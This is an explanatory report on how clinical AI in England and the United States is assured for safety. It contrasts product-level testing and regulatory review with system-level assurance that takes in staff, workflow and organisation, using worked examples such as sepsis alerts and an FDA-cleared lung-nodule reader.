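# Socio-technical safety assurance for healthcare AI

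## How clinical AI is checked today

Clinical AI is machine-learning software that informs or carries out part of a patient's care, such as by reading scans or warning nurses that a patient is getting worse. The people who build, approve and use it disagree about what makes it safe. Some consider a product safe enough once it passes good tests of its own performance. Others think test results are weak evidence of safety until someone has shown that the care around the product is safe too.

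Approval today rests mostly on model-level checks, which test the model or product on its own. System-level assurance means showing that care is safe with the AI in use, taking into account staff, workflow, equipment and organisation as well as the model. The system-level view has gained official support in Britain, where a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare concluded in September 2026 that current approaches suit products that change little, whereas AI products change quickly and depend on the people and organisations around them (HTN, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). England is a good place to follow this debate because its National Health Service (NHS) has one safety standard for the companies that make health software and another for the hospitals that use it.

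### What clinical AI does in a hospital

Scan reading is the most familiar use of clinical AI. The software scores an image or marks a region of it, so that a radiologist looks at a suspected stroke sooner or looks twice at a shadow on a lung. Three-quarters of UK radiology departments now use AI, up from 69% in 2024, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*, a report on the Royal College of Radiologists' 2025 workforce census. The UK government's *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) gives strokes and skin cancers as its two examples of early detection.

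A deterioration alert uses vital signs, blood results and other entries in the electronic record to estimate the chance that a patient will soon get much worse, and it notifies staff when the estimate passes a set threshold. Sepsis alerts, which look for a life-threatening reaction to infection, are one type.

Language-model assistants are the newest of the three. They summarise records, draft letters and answer questions, and some listen to a consultation and write the note. Uptake is uneven, and only 11% of radiology departments use AI to draft reports. Of those departments, 24% told the Royal College of Radiologists that it cuts their workload, the highest figure for any use in the census. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, warn that fluent text can omit a critical diagnosis, build on a false premise or sound more certain than it should. They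 also describe agents, which chain several steps together, such as looking up evidence and then choosing the next test.

Most clinical AI still reaches the market on the basis of standard performance measures. These work when a tester can mark each answer right or wrong, as with an AI that reads scans. They fit language models rather badly, because a task such as writing a discharge letter has no single right answer.

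### Four measures of performance

Imagine a deterioration alert running on 1,000 ward patients, 50 of whom go on to deteriorate.

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert fired | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

**Sensitivity** is the share of deteriorating patients whom the model flags (40 of 50, or 80%). **Specificity** is the share of all other patients whom it does not flag (855 of 950, or 90%). **Positive predictive value** is the share of alerts that are for deteriorating patients (40 of 135, or about 30%).

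The positive predictive value depends on what proportion of a ward's patients deteriorate. On a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, the same alert, with the same sensitivity and specificity, will catch 8 of them and raise 99 false alarms, so about 7% of its alerts will be right. The threshold matters as well, since a hospital that lowers it will catch more deteriorating patients but also get more false alarms.

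**Calibration** is how closely a model's predicted risks match actual outcomes. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of deteriorating, about 20 of them should deteriorate. If only 10 do, the predicted risk is twice the true risk. A model can make this error and still rank patients perfectly by risk. Poor calibration does the most harm where staff act on the number itself, for instance by sending everyone above 20% to a high-dependency bed.

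Baydili and colleagues add that, to interpret these figures, a reader needs to know how testers decided who really had the condition (the reference standard) and how serious each kind of error is. A missed stroke, for example, is far more serious than an unnecessary second look.

### Hazard, harm and risk

None of the four measures assesses safety. Safety engineers define harm as injury to a patient, a hazard as a state of the system that can lead to harm, and risk as a combination of how severe the harm would be and how likely it is.

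For the deterioration alert, one hazard is that a patient is getting worse and nobody on the ward knows. The harm might be a cardiac arrest four hours later. The hazard can arise because the model scored the patient too low, but also because a nurse entered the blood pressure late, the network went down, or the message went to a phone nobody was carrying. Often no harm follows, because a colleague or relative notices in time.

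A system can be reliable, meaning that it does what its designers specified, and still be unsafe, meaning that it causes unacceptable harm. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) gives the example of AI Clinician, a research prototype from Imperial College London that recommends doses of fluid and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. It uses 48 features of the electronic record and gives a new recommendation every four hours. The record misses part of a patient's fluid balance, so the software could recommend more fluid for someone who a doctor at the bedside can see already has too much. It also ignores the patient's earlier states when it makes each recommendation, so it could propose a sudden jump in vasopressor dose that clinicians would normally avoid. In both cases, the software could harm a patient without malfunctioning.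 Habli, Lawton and Porter identified these hazards by reasoning about the design. When they wrote, the prototype had run only on past patients' data and had not directed anyone's treatment.

Conversely, an unreliable alert may do very little harm, for example if it crashes twice a week but a large banner appears on the screen each time and the nurses go back to their scheduled observation rounds.

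Habli and colleagues complain that engineers discussing AI safety often consider only robustness. For example, these engineers report that a model overfits, meaning that it works on the data it learned from but fails on new data, without examining how the failure affects patients.

### Safety assurance and the safety case

Safety assurance is the work of giving people justified confidence that a system is safe. It usually produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. An acceptably safe system still carries some risk. The safety case applies only to the stated use and setting, so a case for an alert on adult wards does not cover the children's ward, and may no longer cover the adult wards once the hospital replaces its record system.

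A safety case needs an argument that connects the test results to the safety claim, so test reports alone are not enough. If the claim is that the alert is acceptably safe on the medical wards of one hospital, the argument might be that the team has identified the hazards, that each has a control, and that the controls work. Test results would support one part of this argument, and a trial with nurses or a record of staff training would support others. Engineers build such arguments using drawing conventions such as Goal Structuring Notation and step-by-step methods such as AMLAS, which was developed at York.

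A socio-technical system is people, tasks, technology and organisation treated as a whole. For the alert, this includes the model, the nurse who takes the observations, the phone that receives the message, the doctor on call and the hospital's rule on how fast the doctor must come.

### From the maker to the bedside

A company that wants to sell its deterioration alert to an English hospital starts by writing down the **intended use**, which specifies the patients, the staff and the decision the alert is for. An alert that prompts a nurse to look at a patient is a different product from one that starts treatment, even if both use the same model. Only the company checks the wording at this stage, although nearly everything later in the process depends on it.

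The company's own team then runs the model on **test data** (patient records not used in its training), compares the output with the reference standard and calculates the four measures. Baydili and colleagues want further evidence for a credible product, including validation by independent groups at other sites and tests on patients as they arrive. The company also keeps a risk management file under ISO 14971, the international standard on risk for medical devices. Its main readers are manufacturers and regulators, according to *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* from the AI and Digital Regulations Service, an official advice service for health and care.

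The intended use then determines the product's **classification**. British law sorts medical devices, including software, into four classes, from Class I for low risk (the NHS gives bandages as an example) through IIa and IIb to Class III for high risk. Higher classes require more thorough evaluation. The company works out the class from the official rules. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published draft regulations on 8 May 2026 that would change these rules and may move some products into a different class, according to the law firm Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* (2026).

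The **regulator's review** is mostly indirect. Every device must be registered with the MHRA before sale, but the agency does not itself examine most algorithms. For most Class I products, the maker declares that it meets the rules. From Class IIa upward, an approved body, which is a certification organisation designated and overseen by the MHRA, audits the maker's quality system and technical documents. Devices with the European Union's CE mark can also enter the British market, and early in 2026 ministers consulted on making that arrangement indefinite, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the future regulations*. None of these reviewers, who look at the maker and its paperwork, visits the ward where the alert will run. The government has since accepted all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations and plans to rely less on one-off approvals, according to National Health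 Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing*.

At **purchase**, the hospital's buyers routinely check that the maker has complied with DCB0129, the NHS clinical safety standard for manufacturers, and can ask to see the supporting safety documents. They may also look for an evaluation by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary minutes* (2025) list NICE evaluation as one of the health system's current sources of assurance, alongside device regulation, the clinical safety standards and the professional regulation of clinicians.

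**Local clinical safety work** follows under a second standard, DCB0160, which applies to the organisation that deploys the software. The two standards share a skeleton. Both the maker and the hospital must appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, who has to be a senior clinician with a current professional registration and training in clinical risk, as NHS England, the body that runs the service, sets out in NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*. The officer carries out or oversees the following work:

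1. The team writes a clinical risk management plan.
2. It goes through the product function by function, often in a workshop, and asks what could go wrong and what that would do to a patient.
3. It enters each hazard in a hazard log, with the possible clinical effect, the controls and the risk that remains.
4. It judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. It presents the reasoning and the evidence in a clinical safety case report.

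The hospital is supposed to start from the maker's assessment and then make its own, which is the first point in the process where anyone looks at the ward. Suppose the maker's log lists the hazard that a missing blood result delays an alert, and the control is an on-screen warning. The hospital's team may know that its night staff carry phones and rarely look at that screen. The warning would do little on those wards, so the hospital has to add another control, such as a text message or a check of the screen at each round.

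General practices have the same duty, but NHS England concedes that a single practice may not have the expertise. Regional NHS bodies can help with the work, but the practice remains responsible for it. Some software falls outside the standards, and the NHS provides a tool for checking whether they apply.

Once the alert is in **use**, staff keep a log of safety incidents, reassess the risks when new ones emerge, and report incidents of wider importance to the manufacturer and to a national service called Learn from Patient Safety Events. Since 16 June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have faced stricter rules on post-market surveillance, the collection of safety and performance data after a product is on sale. They must review those data periodically, report serious incidents to the MHRA, and consider corrective action for products already in use when an incident suggests that others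 could follow. The nurse or doctor who acts on an alert, or decides to ignore it, still answers to a professional regulator.

### The standards date from 2018

NHS England has been reviewing DCB0129 and DCB0160 since 2025 but has not yet revised them. The current versions (4.2 and 3.2) came out in 2018, before hospital wards used language models. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* states that the standards "do not adequately address" the new kinds of risk that AI, machine learning and ambient voice tools bring.

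The review began with 11 focus groups of manufacturers, care providers, safety officers and other experts between January and July 2025. All the groups wanted the standards to stay mandatory, and they concluded that no existing standard could replace them. They also said that the standards did not cover AI governance or interactions between complex systems, and that the current means of enforcing compliance were insufficient. A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*, the official entry for DCB0160. NHS England plans to publish a response setting out how it proposes to revise the standards.

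Sources differ on how binding the standards are. *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, from the AI and Digital Regulations Service, describes the guidance as "legally required". NHS England describes a weaker duty, under which health and care bodies must "have regard to" the standards. A legal change in force since 7 July 2025 turned the duty for information standards of this type into "must comply", and another, in force since 5 February 2026, allows the duty to extend to IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers in future revisions, so the "have regard to" duty still applies to the 2018 texts.

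Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, points out that the standards do not define how a safety case or hazard log should deal with a model's transparency or with drift, the change in a model's performance over time as patients, practice or data change. A revision would need to add this. Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, attributes the gap to the standards' assumption that software is predictable, whereas AI can give different outputs for the same input. Many language models do this, but a scan-reading model that its maker has frozen will normally give the same score to the same image every time. Drift is a concern for both, because even a frozen model can get worse when the patients or the scanners change.

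## The case for checking the model

The NHS standards call for both the hospital and the manufacturer to look for hazards, whereas device regulators have traditionally concentrated on the product. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) says that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built its review for physical devices and for software with predictable outputs, and that it does most of its checking before sale. Many manufacturers and policy writers who favour light rules also want safety checks to centre on the product. These groups disagree about how much checking a product needs and when.

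The FDA's list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). None of the devices uses generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. So testers can mark the answers of most listed products right or wrong. The FDA (2026) has proposed that generative devices undergo benchmark tests and clinical confirmation before they reach patients.

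### How a good product test works

Testing starts with a locked model, so that the version tested is the version sold. Any update then needs a new test or a plan agreed in advance. The chest X-ray reader qXR-Detect has both a locked algorithm and a plan for updates, according to a summary of its FDA record by the consultancy Innolitics.

The test data must be separate from the training data, or the test will not expose overfitting. External validation is harder to pass because it uses data from hospitals that supplied none of the training data, and a model can learn patterns specific to one hospital. For example, if doctors at that hospital order a certain blood test only once they suspect sepsis, the model will do worse where doctors order the test for everyone. Ideally, a team with no stake in the product runs the external validation.

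In 2021, an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert from a supplier of hospital record systems, found its accuracy "substantially worse than the performance reported by its developer", as quoted in a Paragon Health Institute paper by Coleman and Pencina. The problem has persisted. In *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies published since 2017 and found evidence that performance in real use often does not match performance at approval.

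A good test also includes results for subgroups, because a product can perform well on average but badly for one group. If a scan reader detects cancer in 90% of 900 white patients who have it and 50% of 100 Black patients who have it, its overall sensitivity is still 86%. Conteh and colleagues list the lack of such analyses among the main gaps in the evidence.

Unlike these steps, a reader study involves the people who will use the product. Clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the AI. The FDA encourages makers to set their hypotheses, statistical methods and endpoints before the study, according to a summary of its advice by the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe). This stops a maker from choosing the most flattering measure afterwards.

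### A lung-nodule reader cleared in 2026

On 27 May 2026, the FDA cleared Fujifilm's Synapse Lung Nodule AI, which marks possible nodules (small spots that may or may not be cancer) on chest CT scans while a radiologist reads them. Fujifilm's evidence summary, published by the FDA (2026), describes a test on 300 screening scans from three regions of the United States. Three chest radiologists judged, by majority, that 100 scans had at least one nodule and 200 had none. Fifteen chest radiologists then read every scan twice, once with the software and once without, in random order and at least four weeks apart to keep them from remembering the images.

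The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a reader rates a random scan with a nodule as more suspicious than a random scan without one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect reading scores 1. The average AUROC rose from 0.768 without the software to 0.835 with it. A stricter measure, which also requires the reader to locate the nodule, rose from 0.723 to 0.800. Readers also saved about 46 seconds per scan. On its own, the software found 78.3% of nodules and made about three false marks for every four scans.

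This is fairly good evidence that the software helps chest radiologists find nodules on screening scans. It is weaker evidence for other users. The label allows any radiologist to use the product, but all 15 readers were chest specialists. Fujifilm calls the patients "racially diverse", yet its table lists only five of the 300 as Black, one of whom had a nodule, and gives no race for 154. The summary does not break down performance by race, sex or scanner. It also does not give the source of the training scans, so a reader cannot check how far the test counts as external validation.

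### Five arguments for centring on the product

Supporters of product checks point out that a product test is repeatable. Anyone with the same locked model, scans and answer key should get the same figures, whereas a ward changes with every shift. Outsiders can therefore check a maker's claims, as they did with the Epic alert, and buyers in different hospitals can rely on the same figures. To compare two products, however, a buyer needs results for both on the same data. The FDA's usual route, 510(k), does not require this. Under it, the maker must show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Fujifilm's summary compares its product's features with those of an older product, ClearRead CT, but gives performance figures only for its own. The Coalition for Health AI has proposed independent laboratories that would test products on data pooled from several health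 systems, which could give buyers comparable results.

Another argument is that responsibility should lie with a party that can fix the fault. A maker can retrain the model and send the correction to every hospital, which no ward can do. Coleman and Pencina add that US law may shield a device maker from some liability when a clinician who was informed of the risks chose the device for the patient. They argue that this protection would not cover complex AI whose workings clinicians cannot assess, which gives makers a strong reason to find faults early.

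A recent dispute in the United States shows why makers still need someone to check their work. Harrison.ai, an Australian firm, asked the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review if the maker already had a clearance and met certain conditions. It called the current rules "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI", as quoted in Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that entirely new products could then enter clinical use without FDA review.

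The FDA refused the 510(k) exemption on 1 April 2026. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency's reply covered every device cleared under one product code over several years. The agency had put every one of those applications on hold at some point, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing or its results, and many came from makers with an earlier authorisation. This is strong evidence for outside review of products, although it covers only one product code. It does not show that makers can fix every fault. For example, the hospital has to deal with an alert that goes to a phone nobody is carrying.

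Cost is another reason to check centrally. Fujifilm's test needed three specialists to judge 300 scans, or 900 readings if each of them saw every scan. Repeating that step at 1,000 hospitals would then take 900,000 readings for this product alone. Coleman and Pencina argue that most health systems lack the staff for such work, and that the national cost could greatly exceed the cost of developing the product, though they give no figures. They also report that the FDA has too few staff to evaluate every AI device it is responsible for, so a single national reviewer can become a bottleneck.

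The saving is real only if the national result holds locally, and Coleman and Pencina accept that performance depends heavily on a hospital's patients, staff training and rules for using the AI. Their argument is also mainly about repeating accuracy tests. A DCB0160 hazard workshop does not need a labelled dataset, though it also requires resources.

Supporters also argue that a good ward cannot make a bad model safe. Suppose the deterioration alert from the earlier example caught 10 of the 50 deteriorating patients instead of 40. Nurses might find the patients it missed on their rounds, but then the rounds would be keeping those patients safe, and the alert would add little except interruptions.

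The case for checking the model is strongest where staff cannot see its errors. Harrison.ai's petition claimed that radiologists would readily notice when a change had made the software less safe. The FDA answered that a doctor reading a screening mammogram often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. The case is weaker where failure is obvious, as when an alert crashes and nurses see a banner and return to their rounds. In both situations, the argument shows only that care needs a sound model, which can still fail on a badly run ward.

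The most practical objection to a system-wide duty is that "the whole system" has no clear boundary. The safety of an alert depends on the nurse, the phone and the doctor on call, but also on the laboratory's speed, the number of intensive care beds and next year's staffing budget. An inspector can check whether a maker tested a named version of a model. Judging when a hospital has assured everything that matters is much harder, and the duty is hard to enforce because nobody can finish it.

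This is a serious problem, but a rule can set the scope of the work. DCB0160, for example, limits it to one product in one organisation. Enforcement of DCB0160 is also weak, as the focus groups in NHS England's review said.

It is not always clear what counts as a product either. When Coleman and Pencina wrote, the FDA did not review prediction tools that health systems build for themselves, those that suppliers of electronic health records such as Epic offer to customers, or tools that listen to consultations. By their account, the Epic alert had not been through FDA review, so its poor result in 2021 is not evidence that FDA review fails, though it is a good reason not to rely on makers' own figures.

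### The Paragon proposal

Coleman and Pencina wrote their paper for the Paragon Health Institute, a free-market health policy think tank in the United States. Coleman is a research fellow there, and Pencina is chief data scientist at Duke Health, a hospital group. They call premarket review "necessary but not sufficient" and want to add checks after sale without heavily burdening hospitals.

Their main concern is unpredictability, by which they mean that a device may give different outputs for the same input, either straight away or months later. They would sort devices by this and by the risk of harm:

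- Devices that are predictable or pose little risk would stay under existing incident reporting and outcome monitoring.
- Adaptive devices, which keep learning after sale, would repeat their premarket test on the same stored data. The tests would ideally take place one, three, six and twelve months after installation, then yearly.
- Devices with built-in randomness, such as language models, would need continuous monitoring on real patients. Hospitals would track false positives and false negatives, and for language models also invented facts, invented references and answers that miss the question.

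Results from both kinds of check would go into a registry shared by the health systems that use the same device. The registry would hold summary figures rather than patient records. If results were poor at one hospital, the hospital and the maker would look for a local cause. If they were poor at many, the maker would have to act. The scheme would be voluntary. Coleman and Pencina suggest lower liability for those who join, and admit that the registry would depend in some ways on many joining.

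Repeating a stored test takes little effort, and it should reveal when an adaptive model has got worse. But the stored scans stay the same, so the test would miss drift in a locked scan reader's performance after a hospital bought a new scanner. A locked reader could escape both new checks anyway, because it is predictable in Coleman and Pencina's sense. A maker that knows the test data could also tune its model to them.

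The registry is more promising, because it would use results from real care and could show that one hospital is doing worse than others with the same product. But makers and hospitals would review bad trends first, and one stated aim is to avoid sending the FDA reports of problems caused by deployment or the local population. That may be sensible for an agency that regulates devices, but it means a regulator might never learn of a fault in how a hospital uses the AI, even though such a fault can hurt patients as much as one in the model.

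The FDA does not regard postmarket monitoring as a substitute for review before sale. It cited the limits of such monitoring as one reason for denying Harrison.ai's petition, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review.

### One population and one use

Most people who favour product checks accept that a test result holds only for the population and use tested. The FDA relied on this point against Harrison.ai, arguing that work done for one detection or diagnosis task may not carry over to another, because each needs its own knowledge of the clinical workflow, representative data and way of deciding the right answer. The agency also conceded, in draft guidance from January 2025 quoted in the Paragon paper, that testing before sale may not completely control the risks, because the settings in which a device works can change.

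Fujifilm's label shows how narrow a tested use can be. It covers use by radiologists to find nodules on lung cancer screening scans with both lungs in view, and excludes judging whether a nodule is cancerous. If a hospital ran the software on emergency scans of patients with chest pain, the hospital could not work out from the figures for the 300 screening scans how many nodules the software would miss.

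## The case for judging the whole care system

A hospital can follow the label on a product like Fujifilm's to the letter and still harm patients with it. A radiologist with a long backlog might accept the software's marks without looking properly, or a patient with a flagged nodule might wait months for a follow-up scan. Safety engineers and human-factors researchers, who study how people, tasks and equipment fit together, start from failures like these. Their argument for system-level assurance runs as follows:

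1. Patients come to harm through what staff and equipment do to them, or fail to do for them.
2. What staff do depends on whether they see the AI's output, trust it, check it and act on it.
3. Whether they see, trust, check and act depends on staffing, workflow and organisation.
4. So no test of the model alone can show that care is safe with the AI in use.

### From an output to a patient

A risk score affects a patient only through the care that follows. The health policy institute Duke-Margolis (2026) gives the usual definition of a patient safety event as any process, action or omission that causes or could cause harm. Omissions matter here because a missed case of sepsis causes harm by delaying treatment. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) similarly ties harm to use, defining AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Some harm does not come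 through treatment, however. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) also counts privacy breaches as harm, and a leaked record can hurt a patient who was treated well.

A member of staff usually has to act on an AI system's output before it affects treatment. Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024), in *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, point out that hospitals already have non-AI systems that identify many deteriorating patients, and that staff do not always escalate treatment in response. If the main problem is slow action, a more accurate alert may change very little. A correct output can even make care worse. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a threshold that finds more true cases but sends specialists more referrals than they can handle, so everyone waits longer.

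When a clinician makes the final decision, the maker has to assess the clinician and the software together. Habli and colleagues argued in 2020, using the AI Clinician sepsis prototype, that a doctor who gets a recommendation has two poor options. The doctor can work out the answer independently, in which case the software adds little, or accept the advice blindly. In practice, a doctor can also choose to check only the advice that looks odd. But how well that works depends on the doctor's time and experience, which testing the software alone would not measure.

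The argument is weaker when no clinician sees the output. Macrae (2024), in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, reports worries about "hard" triage, in which an AI removes X-rays it scores as normal from the radiologist's list. The patient's outcome then depends much more directly on the model's accuracy. Even so, the hospital decides whether anyone audits a sample of the removed images (one clinician suggested 10%), and that decision affects how long a fault goes unnoticed.

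Macrae's study is also the fullest source on how organisation shapes the use of AI. It draws on interviews with 35 people who worked on AI in English healthcare, held between August 2019 and August 2021. About half were regulators or standard-setters, and the rest were mainly developers, clinicians and managers. One clinician did not want an AI that filled the list of urgent cases with "junk". Others pointed out that a clinic may redesign its whole day around scan results that arrive while the patient is still in the room, so a software failure could stop the clinic. Regulators described a gap between approving a product and using it in a particular service, where rules were sparse or missing.

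These interviews are good evidence of what informed people worry about, but they cannot show how often the problems occur. They also predate the use of language models on wards. Macrae sorted the answers using a framework of socio-technical risks from an earlier study of a fatal self-driving car crash, so the interview study was likely to find socio-technical risks.

Some organisational effects are easy to miss from outside. Sujan, a human-factors specialist, notes that a nurse checking an infusion pump can also find out how the patient is feeling. A hospital that automates the pump check could lose this check on the patient without anyone deciding to drop it.

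The argument for judging the whole care system holds in most cases, but a hospital would not need to study the ward if every plausible ward would respond safely to any output the model could give. Software that only reorders a short list, which a radiologist will read in full within the hour, might come close. The maker of a sepsis alert could instead state conditions, such as "safe if a nurse responds within 15 minutes", but someone would then have to check that the ward meets them, which is already system-level work.

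### Two wards with the same alert

In a hypothetical example, two wards of 1,000 patients each use the same sepsis alert, which has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Ward A has 100 patients with sepsis and enough staff to act in time on 90% of true alerts. Ward B has 20 patients with sepsis, and its staff act in time on only half of true alerts. The alert's maker then offers ward B a more sensitive version.

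| | Ward A | Ward B | Ward B after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| True alerts | 80 | 16 | 18 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 | 196 |
| True alerts that staff act on in time | 90% | 50% | 35% |
| Patients who benefit | 72 | 8 | 6.3 |
| Share of sepsis patients who benefit | 72% | 40% | 31.5% |

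The share of sepsis patients who benefit is the sensitivity multiplied by the response rate. That is 72% in ward A (80% × 90%) and 40% in ward B (80% × 50%). The same software, with the same test results, helps nearly twice the share of patients in ward A as in ward B.

The update catches two more patients in ward B but doubles the false alerts. Staff now get 214 alerts, about 8% of them correct, compared with 14% before. If staff then act in time on only 35% of true alerts, about six patients benefit instead of eight. The update would help only if staff still acted in time on more than about 44% of true alerts.

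A maker could work out most of this table without visiting the ward, because the sensitivity, the specificity and the number of sepsis cases give the counts of true and false alerts. But no set of stored patient records contains the response rate. A reader study like Fujifilm's does measure what people do with the output, but its readers had no phone alerts or other patients to deal with.

Ward B could also improve most by raising its response rate. An alert that caught every case would help 10 patients if staff still acted on half the cases. Keeping the old alert and raising the response rate to 75% would help 12.

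The example assumes that timely action always helps, that nobody would have noticed these patients without the alert, and that false alerts only take up attention, when some also lead to unnecessary antibiotics. The fall from 50% to 35% is also an assumption, though the direction is plausible, since Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat.

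### Safety as an emergent property

Safety engineers call what happens in ward B an emergent property, which is a property of a whole that comes from how its parts interact and so cannot be found by examining any one part. The idea is part of systems theory, which developed in the 1930s and 1940s because engineers and scientists were encountering systems too complex to understand by taking them apart. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) applies it to safety. An engineer can test how reliably a valve opens and closes on a workbench, but cannot say whether the valve is safe without knowing what plant it will go into.

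Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, separates accidents in which a component fails from accidents in which every component works as designed. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander was the second kind. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during descent, they produced stray signals, as engineers expected. The software treated the signals as a sign that the craft had landed, as its specification required, and shut down the engines, causing a crash. Neither the legs nor the software had malfunctioned, but the designers had not considered how the two would interact.

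Even without AI, a laboratory can analyse a blood sample correctly but the result may not reach the doctor properly through the electronic record. In *Safety-III*, Leveson considers such communication failures harder to prevent than errors in the analysis itself.

Measuring each part of a system separately and then combining the figures gives a wrong answer when one part changes another, as happened on Ward B. Before the update, a manager might have multiplied the new sensitivity of 90% by the old response rate of 50% and expected nine patients to benefit. About six did, because the extra false alerts changed how staff responded.

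*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies Leveson's argument to AI. It responds to the International AI Safety Report, in which 96 experts survey the risks of general-purpose AI. The report's glossary describes safety largely in terms of avoiding harmful outputs, and its definition of a system includes models, interfaces and filters but not the people who use them. Dobbe objects that this definition is too narrow because it rules out remedies such as staff training, work protocols or a ban on certain uses, and concludes that AI models "cannot be safe in isolation".

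Advocates of the systems view disagree about how good the model has to be. Habli, Sujan and Lawton call strong model performance necessary for safe clinical use, though not sufficient. Leveson and Dobbe hold that high reliability is not even necessary. Dobbe's example is weather forecasting in aviation, where wrong forecasts rarely endanger a flight because crews get live measurements and train for sudden changes.

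Both positions can be right for different products, because the accuracy a model needs depends on what else in the system would catch its mistakes. Hourly rounds may make up for a mediocre deterioration alert, but a model that reads mammograms needs to be more accurate because doctors often cannot see its errors.

This view is now common in the research literature. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating decision support, describes the literature as converging on patient safety as an emergent property of the whole socio-technical system. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Habli, Sujan, Lawton and their York colleagues often write together, and Dobbe relies mainly on Leveson. The argument should therefore be judged on its premises rather than on how many papers repeat it.

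### Asking about use instead of technology

For a hospital, the argument changes what to ask before buying. The 2024 article by Habli, Sujan and Lawton imagines a sales team offering a hospital an AI that recognises deteriorating patients. The team has regulatory approval, published results that match or beat clinicians, other hospitals already using the product and a first-year discount. The article sets the questions that such a pitch invites beside the ones its authors want clinicians to ask:

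| Technology-centred question | Systems question |
|---|---|
| How can AI take over what people do? | How can AI help people do it better? |
| How do we know that the AI is safe? | How do we know that using the AI is safe? |
| Where do we put a human to keep the AI's decisions safe? | How can people and AI decide safely as a team? |

The article illustrates the first row with emergency calls. Ambulance call handlers miss more than a quarter of cardiac arrests, and developers have built AI that listens to calls and tries to recognise an arrest itself. A designer who began with the handlers' difficulties might build something else, such as software that cleans up a bad phone line or makes slurred speech easier to understand.

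The authors say a European CE mark does not guarantee safety, because safety depends on how the hospital fits the product into its work. They warn of scope creep, in which staff start using a tool approved for screening or triage to make diagnoses.

The row about teamwork goes against the common reassurance that a human takes the final decision. NHS guidance requires this, so many developers add a clinician at the end of the process. According to Habli and colleagues, that clinician may be blamed for decisions over which they had little control. Alternatively, the AI could make only the decisions it can make with high certainty, with nobody rechecking them, while clinicians handle the rest. So a systems view does not always mean more human checking, and this design would rely more heavily on tests of the model.

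The article is an opinion piece built around an imaginary sale, and it does not test whether hospitals that ask the systems questions buy better products. Some evidence suggests that few projects ask them. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects from a York research programme on assuring AI and robots, seven of them in health and social care. Only one project, which adapted an AI platform for the Welsh Ambulance Service, used a method for understanding the wider work system. Its team first observed and interviewed people about the work.

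The result is striking because the programme's purpose was safety assurance. But Preston and colleagues judged in hindsight that other projects "could have" gained from a wider analysis, and did not redo any project to see which hazards its team had missed.

### A five-stage pathway to harm

Knowing that the whole system matters does not tell a hospital where to look. Sebin and Karaman Sebin, who published their paper in September 2026, offer a map. They divide the route from a weakness in the AI to an injured patient into five stages and put a control point, which they call a gate, at each:

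| Stage | Question at the control point | Examples of what to measure | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream vulnerability | Are the prediction target and the data valid? | Missing data, under-represented groups | Developer or data steward, clinical owner |
| AI behaviour | Does the model work reliably here? | Local accuracy, errors by subgroup | Model owner or developer, hospital |
| Response of staff and workflow | Can staff oversee the AI properly? | Agreement with wrong advice, overrides, alert burden | Workflow owner, clinical or human-factors leaders |
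| Decision or system effect | Can services cope with what follows? | Referrals, waiting times, workload | Clinical service, operations, safety team |
| Downstream harm | Do incident reports allow learning? | Harm and near misses per use | Safety team, system owner, developer |

Each control point also has a review schedule, a limit that triggers escalation and a planned response. The hospital sets these limits in advance, because a number of false alerts that is tolerable on a well-staffed ward may be too many elsewhere.

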